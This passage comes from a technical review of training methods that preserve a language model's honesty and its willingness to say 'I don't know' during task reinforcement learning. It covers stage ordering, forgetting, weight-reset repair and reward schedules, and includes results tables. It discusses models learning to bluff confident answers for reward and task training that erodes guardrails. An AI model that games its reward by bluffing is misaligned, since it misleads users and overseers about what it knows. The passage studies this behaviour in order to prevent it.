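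The 96% result also required the adapter to be on while the model reread its answer, so the system had to process the whole conversation again. Turning the adapter on only for the review avoided this but lowered average accuracy to 85–87%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review prompts, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

Separate weights don't stop the model from exploiting its reward. Like a separate confidence estimator, the adapter may also become outdated as task training continues.

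## Training for one objective first and the other afterwards

A developer can also train for the two objectives at different times, so that no single update combines their gradients. But the later stage still changes the weights that the earlier one trained. Task training after honesty training can stop the model from abstaining, and training to restore honesty after task training can lower accuracy. If the reward changes during a single run, the early phase can eliminate a behaviour that the later phase depends on.

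### How much a later stage forgets

Reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each model on tasks it had not been trained on, including mathematics and safety. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved performance on the trained task with almost no loss on the others, while supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on the other tasks.

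The main reason is that GRPO learns from on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model has just written. The KL penalty mattered little in most of the runs. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers regenerated the training answers from the current model at the start of each epoch. On-policy data keeps the weight changes small, too. When Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the weight change had a norm of 6.5 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 2.36 after fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers and 0.78 after reinforcement learning.

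Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in a 3-billion-parameter language model.

Neither study measured calibration or abstention. There is reason to expect abstention to decline more than the abilities they did measure, because the new reward ignores those abilities, whereas a task reward discourages "I don't know". The model would therefore learn not to abstain, in addition to any forgetting.

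### Honesty first

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends training preferences and safety before task reinforcement learning, because task training would otherwise weaken a guardrail if that slightly raised the completion rate. The baseline measurements suggest that this order isn't enough protection, since abstention fell during task training in both Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models had received general instruction training, though, and a literature search found no study that trained a language model on a calibration or abstention reward and then switched to a task-only reward.

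Such a loss can happen quickly. In a simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks first learned from humans to respect a constraint, then trained in an environment that rewarded only task completion. They broke the constraint less than 1% of the time before the second stage, and more than 99% of the time within five exposures to each situation once it began. Networks that kept replaying the earlier examples stayed close to their original behaviour. Replay can also preserve bad habits. When task training came first, a network with full replay still broke the constraint about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of learning from humans.

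For language models, the nearest equivalent is to keep some honesty problems in the task stage. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their mathematics problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The accuracy columns are averages over five mathematics test sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Abstention on unsolvable word problems: task only | With 10% unanswerable | Accuracy: task only | With 10% unanswerable |
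|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 49% | 47% |

The smallest model needed a share of 30% before it learned to abstain. Larger shares reduced accuracy more, and at 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. Abstention also spread to unanswerable factual questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them. But all the answerable test questions were in mathematics, so the model may also have declined factual questions it could have answered.

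### Repairing honesty after task training

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that supervised fine-tuning damages a model's ability to admit ignorance more than its ability to recognize it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much less honest on questions it should decline. Training it for only 60 steps on "I don't know" examples restored much of that honesty. Linear probes fitted to the original model's activations also still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

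The probes are the better evidence, since 60 steps might be enough to teach new refusal behavior. But the probe questions came from FalseQA, a dataset built around false premises, so a probe could learn to detect odd premises without measuring the model's knowledge.

If the knowledge is intact, a repair can be small. Their method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), does no further training:

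1. It takes 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples and calculates the average squared gradient for each neuron's weights. This gives every neuron an importance score for honesty, s_hon, and one for the task, s_task.
2. It ranks neurons by s_hon × log(s_hon/s_task) and keeps the top half in each layer.
3. It finds the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved these neurons the most, relative to their original size, and resets the neurons there to their values before fine-tuning. This changes 20% of the parameters.
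4. The neighbouring neurons still have their fine-tuned values, so the reset ones no longer fit them. A correction to the reset weights brings each layer's outputs on the honesty examples back towards those of the original model.

The ranking only roughly favours neurons that matter to honesty and not to the task. A neuron with an honesty score of 4 and a task score of 1 gets 4 × ln 4 ≈ 5.5, while one with scores of 10 and 5 gets 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9, so HCNR would reset the second neuron first even though the task depends on it more.

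The table compares HCNR with other repairs of the HotpotQA model, including DPO and a related preference-training method, ORPO. Honesty scores are averages over five test sets. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Repair | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% | 8.8 min |
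| Same examples mixed into task fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2% | – |
| DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0% | 42.8 min |
| ORPO | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6% | 31.0 min |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% | 3.9 min |

F1 makes all the repairs look better than they are. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 67, and the mixed-data model scored almost the same on three of the five sets. The refusal gap is more informative, and HCNR still comes first by that measure, with an 11.5-point improvement and a loss of about a third of a point in accuracy. But HCNR worsened the refusal gap on FalseQA, where it shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points.

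The correction in step 4 seems to matter more than the choice of neurons. Without the correction, the average gap was 33.1 points, barely above the gap with no repair. With the correction but randomly chosen neurons, it was 36.3. HCNR again had the largest gap after fine-tuning on medical questions (46.2 points, against 29.6 for DPO). But the medical model got only about 10% of its task questions right, so that run is weak evidence on whether HCNR preserves a useful skill.

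HCNR can only restore honesty that the original model had, and these experiments repaired damage from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe results, described earlier, suggest that a model can keep the relevant knowledge after reinforcement learning too. No one has tested whether resetting weights would make the model express that knowledge again.

Repair by further training can do more damage. DCPO, which gives the confidence tokens their own reward, normally learns calibration from the current model's answers. When Ma and colleagues used off-policy calibration training instead, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. This was the largest accuracy drop in their ablations. They attribute the damage to interference with reasoning the model had already learned, which fits the evidence on forgetting. Still, accuracy was only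 about a point below that of the task-only model when that model had to state its confidence, and ECE was much lower.

Work on harmful requests supports the same conclusion. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how training a model to reason weakens its refusals, and how restoring those refusals weakens its reasoning. To address this, the model writes its own safety training examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, this method improved safety more than GRPO did, with comparable reasoning performance. A developer who uses training to restore a model's honesty should probably also train on that model's own answers, and sample new ones as the model changes.

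### Starting generous and then cutting the payoff

A changing reward can keep honesty alive through the part of a run where bluffing would otherwise take over. For a target payoff at which honest attempts would at first earn less on average than bluffs (pr/b below 1, as explained earlier), Bottman and Oblomkov propose two phases:

1. Train with the checker at a payoff where pr/b is above 1, so that the model keeps making attempts and its success rate rises.
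2. Measure the current success rate, p_t, on fresh problems. Once p_t × r/b would exceed 1 at the lower payoff the developer actually wants, cut to that payoff.

The generous phase has to end because a more generous reward can change which policy gets the most reward. The phase also settles the model's verdicts on the other kind of problem (working programs, or goals that do follow), which removes the early dip in honesty.

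The three-level Datalog runs described earlier, in which extra training first raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, tested this schedule. The generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only valid proofs and lists. The target payoff was r/b = 1.39.

| Training before the low payoff | pr/b at the start of the low payoff | Lowest honesty | Final honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels: none (3 runs) | 0.92 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
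| Three levels: generous phase (3 runs) | 1.07 | at least 67% | 78–82% |
| Two levels: none (4 runs) | 0.95 | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| Two levels: generous phase (1 run) | 1.06 | 89% | 99% |
| Two levels: generous phase with random rewards (1 run) | 0.93 | 29% | 83% |

In the two-level run with the checker, bluffs returned after the cut. They reached about 8% of answers on underivable goals, then fell to 2% because by then attempts succeeded often enough to earn more reward than bluffs.

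The rule may be stricter than necessary, since the model in the last row recovered from a cut at 0.93. But a three-level model cut at the same ratio after its generous phase was only 38% honest after 100 steps, so relying on such a recovery would be unwise.

All three successful three-level runs started from the same generously trained model, which had also trained for 200 more steps than the models it was compared with. The generous phase in those runs gave no reward for an unproved claim. A code reviewer can't prove that a program is correct, so the same scheme would never reward the right verdict on a working program. On code, the generous phase would have to keep b above zero and below the ceiling described earlier, and Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test the schedule on code.

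### Learning to answer before learning to abstain

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two training phases to keep the model from abstaining too much early on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped early at all three batch sizes, and at the smallest, 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. They attribute this to rollout groups containing only abstentions and wrong answers, where abstaining always has a positive advantage. Among groups that mixed abstentions with answers, these were the most common.

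KARL's own reward depends on whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. The first stage of training uses this reward for half the questions and a plain task reward for the other half. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question.

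The score column gives right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Training on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 |
| Task reward only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 |
| TruthRL (fixed reward of +1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | 19 |
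| KARL, no task-reward questions in the first stage | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 22 |
| KARL, only task-reward questions in the first stage | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% | 11 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 |

The mixed first stage clearly helps accuracy, but the second stage gives some of that accuracy up. In Gao and colleagues' ablation, the full method's share of right answers was 7.9 points lower than with the first stage alone, and its share of wrong answers was 14.7 points lower. That is often a good trade, but it doesn't support their description of the second stage as removing errors without sacrificing accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KARL got more questions right than TruthRL (26.3% against 11.9%) but also more wrong (24.2% against 5.1%), so TruthRL has the higher score, 7 against 2.

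A calculation that isn't in the paper shows that KARL's reward also has a hidden threshold for abstaining. Suppose a group of eight contains one abstention and seven attempts, each right with probability p, and the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by σ. The expected advantage of abstaining is 1.75 × ((1 − p)⁷ − p), which is negative once p exceeds about 20%. With groups of sixteen, the limit is about 13%. While attempts are common, KARL therefore encourages answers that are much more likely to be wrong than right. The threshold depends on the group size, when it should depend on how harmful an error is.

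The risk of training in the wrong order is clearest in the run that used only the task reward in its first stage. By the end of that stage the model never abstained. Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never samples, so the abstention rate stayed at zero in the second stage. The 60-step recovery suggests that supervised examples could restore the behaviour.

### When to stop, and what to test again

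KARL switches stages at a fixed time, which its authors list as a limitation. The evidence supports stopping on measurements instead, although no study has tested these rules together:

| Stage | When to end it |
|---|---|
| Task training after honesty training | Accuracy stops rising, or an honesty measure falls by more than its margin of error at two checkpoints in a row |
| Task training before an abstention reward | As above, or abstention falls to about 1% of sampled answers |
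| Honesty repair | Honesty reaches its target, or accuracy falls by more than its margin of error |
| Generous payoff | The lower end of the 95% interval for p_t, multiplied by the target r/b, exceeds 1 |

The 1% figure is a rule of thumb. When 1% of attempts are abstentions, about 8% of groups of eight contain one, and at 0.1% fewer than 1% do. For the last rule, 400 attempts on different problems are just enough in the three-level case, because a measured rate of 0.77 has a margin of about 0.04, and the low end of that range, 0.73, times 1.39 is slightly above 1.

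KL divergence from the stage's starting model is a useful early warning because measuring it requires only task prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over those prompts, and a developer can estimate it by sampling answers from the starting model and comparing their log-probabilities under that model and the trained one. It can't replace an honesty test, because a large drop in abstention may barely change it. If abstention on the training prompts falls from 1% to 0.01%, that adds less than 0.04 to the divergence per answer (in natural-log units), and ordinary changes in wording could easily hide so small an increase.

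After each stage, the developer should retrain any separate confidence estimator, then repeat all the baseline measurements for both objectives. The developer should compare the new checkpoint with the original model as well as with the previous stage, because several small losses could each pass as noise. Prompts that don't mention honesty or grading are especially important for late checkpoints, given the sensitivity to the grader that Højmark and colleagues found.

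Before more task training, it's also worth testing whether the honesty will last. The copied-checkpoint test from the section on gradients works here too, with a few dozen steps of task training instead of a few. If honesty drops quickly in the copy, the next stage needs honesty problems mixed in from its first step.
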